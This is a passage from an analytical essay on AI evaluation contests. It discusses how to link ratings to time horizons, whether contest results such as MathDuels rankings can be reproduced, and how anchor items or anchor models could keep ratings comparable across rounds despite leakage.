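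One solution is to connect the rating to tasks that mean something outside the contest. Epoch AI does this for its Capabilities Index, which uses the linking method of Ho and colleagues. Index values are abstract, so Epoch's website converts each one into the scores a model at that level should get on particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues also related their scale to *time horizons*, the time people need for tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. They estimate that a one-unit increase in capability corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times as long.

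The capability scale predicted these time horizons fairly well (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect). One benchmark, FrontierMath, predicted them even better (0.97), but the researchers discount this because only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and high correlations are easy to get from so few. The conversion also depends on measurements of how long people take on a fixed set of tasks, which comparisons between models can't provide.

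*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that estimated difficulties may all change when the group of solvers changes, and instead rates how much of each of several abilities a question demands. This could give a new question a difficulty before any model has tried it. But few people could reliably rate the hardest questions that participants write.

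### Can anyone check the result?

An auditor can repeat a fixed test by giving the same items to the same model, but can't repeat a contest this way because the old questions are no longer new, the proposers would write different ones next time, and a commercial model may have changed or disappeared. Henniger and Poesia did publish all the duels from The Token Games, so anyone can run the puzzles again, check the answers and recalculate the ratings. This can reveal a scoring mistake, but it can't establish whether a model was unlucky in the questions it received.

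Running the contest again would give a second sample, not an exact repeat of the first. The overall order might be nearly the same, as it was when The Token Games ran three times, but a developer who disputes a rating cares about one model. In MathDuels, a model's plausible range averaged about five of the 19 places. Kimi K2.5 came tenth but could plausibly have placed anywhere from sixth to thirteenth. If a legal duty depended on finishing in the top ten, either side could cite that range in an appeal.

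### Should some items stay fixed?

Organisers could reuse the same anchor items in every round, though each round would then be slightly less novel. By comparing scores on these anchors, they could tell whether models had improved since last year and put both years' questions on one scale. Auditors could also repeat the anchor tests. Akhtar and colleagues point out that regulation needs stable measuring tools, but warn that fixed lists of benchmarks are especially vulnerable because regulators often can't update them as fast as they go stale.

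The main argument against anchors is that they can leak, and a leak can shift the whole scale. Suppose a contest has 30 anchors and 300 new questions. After the anchors leak, accuracy on them rises from 50 to 73 percent, although the models are no better than last year's. The calculation treats this as a gain in ability of one unit, or 174 Elo points, so it overestimates every model's rating and every new question's difficulty by that amount. If all the models had seen the anchors, the ranking within the year would barely change, so the organisers might not notice.

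Keeping the anchors secret and replacing a fifth of them each round would limit the damage. Each anchor would then appear in only five rounds, and the four-fifths that carry over would still link one round to the next. Organisers could also check whether any anchor suddenly becomes easier than the others, since it has probably leaked. This check fails if all the anchors leak together. Any given set will also eventually become too easy for strong models to be informative.

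A model can serve as the anchor instead. If the organisers keep a copy of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, it can answer each round's new questions, and its results show how hard they are compared with the old ones. There are no fixed items to leak, and the model learns nothing from earlier rounds. But it falls behind newer models. Once the leading models are 800 points ahead, it gets only about 1 percent right on questions that they get right half the time, so its score is little guide to how hard those questions are. The organisers would then have to link it to a newer model, and the errors accumulate with each link. With a standard error of 52 points per link, a comparison across four links would have a standard error of about 104.
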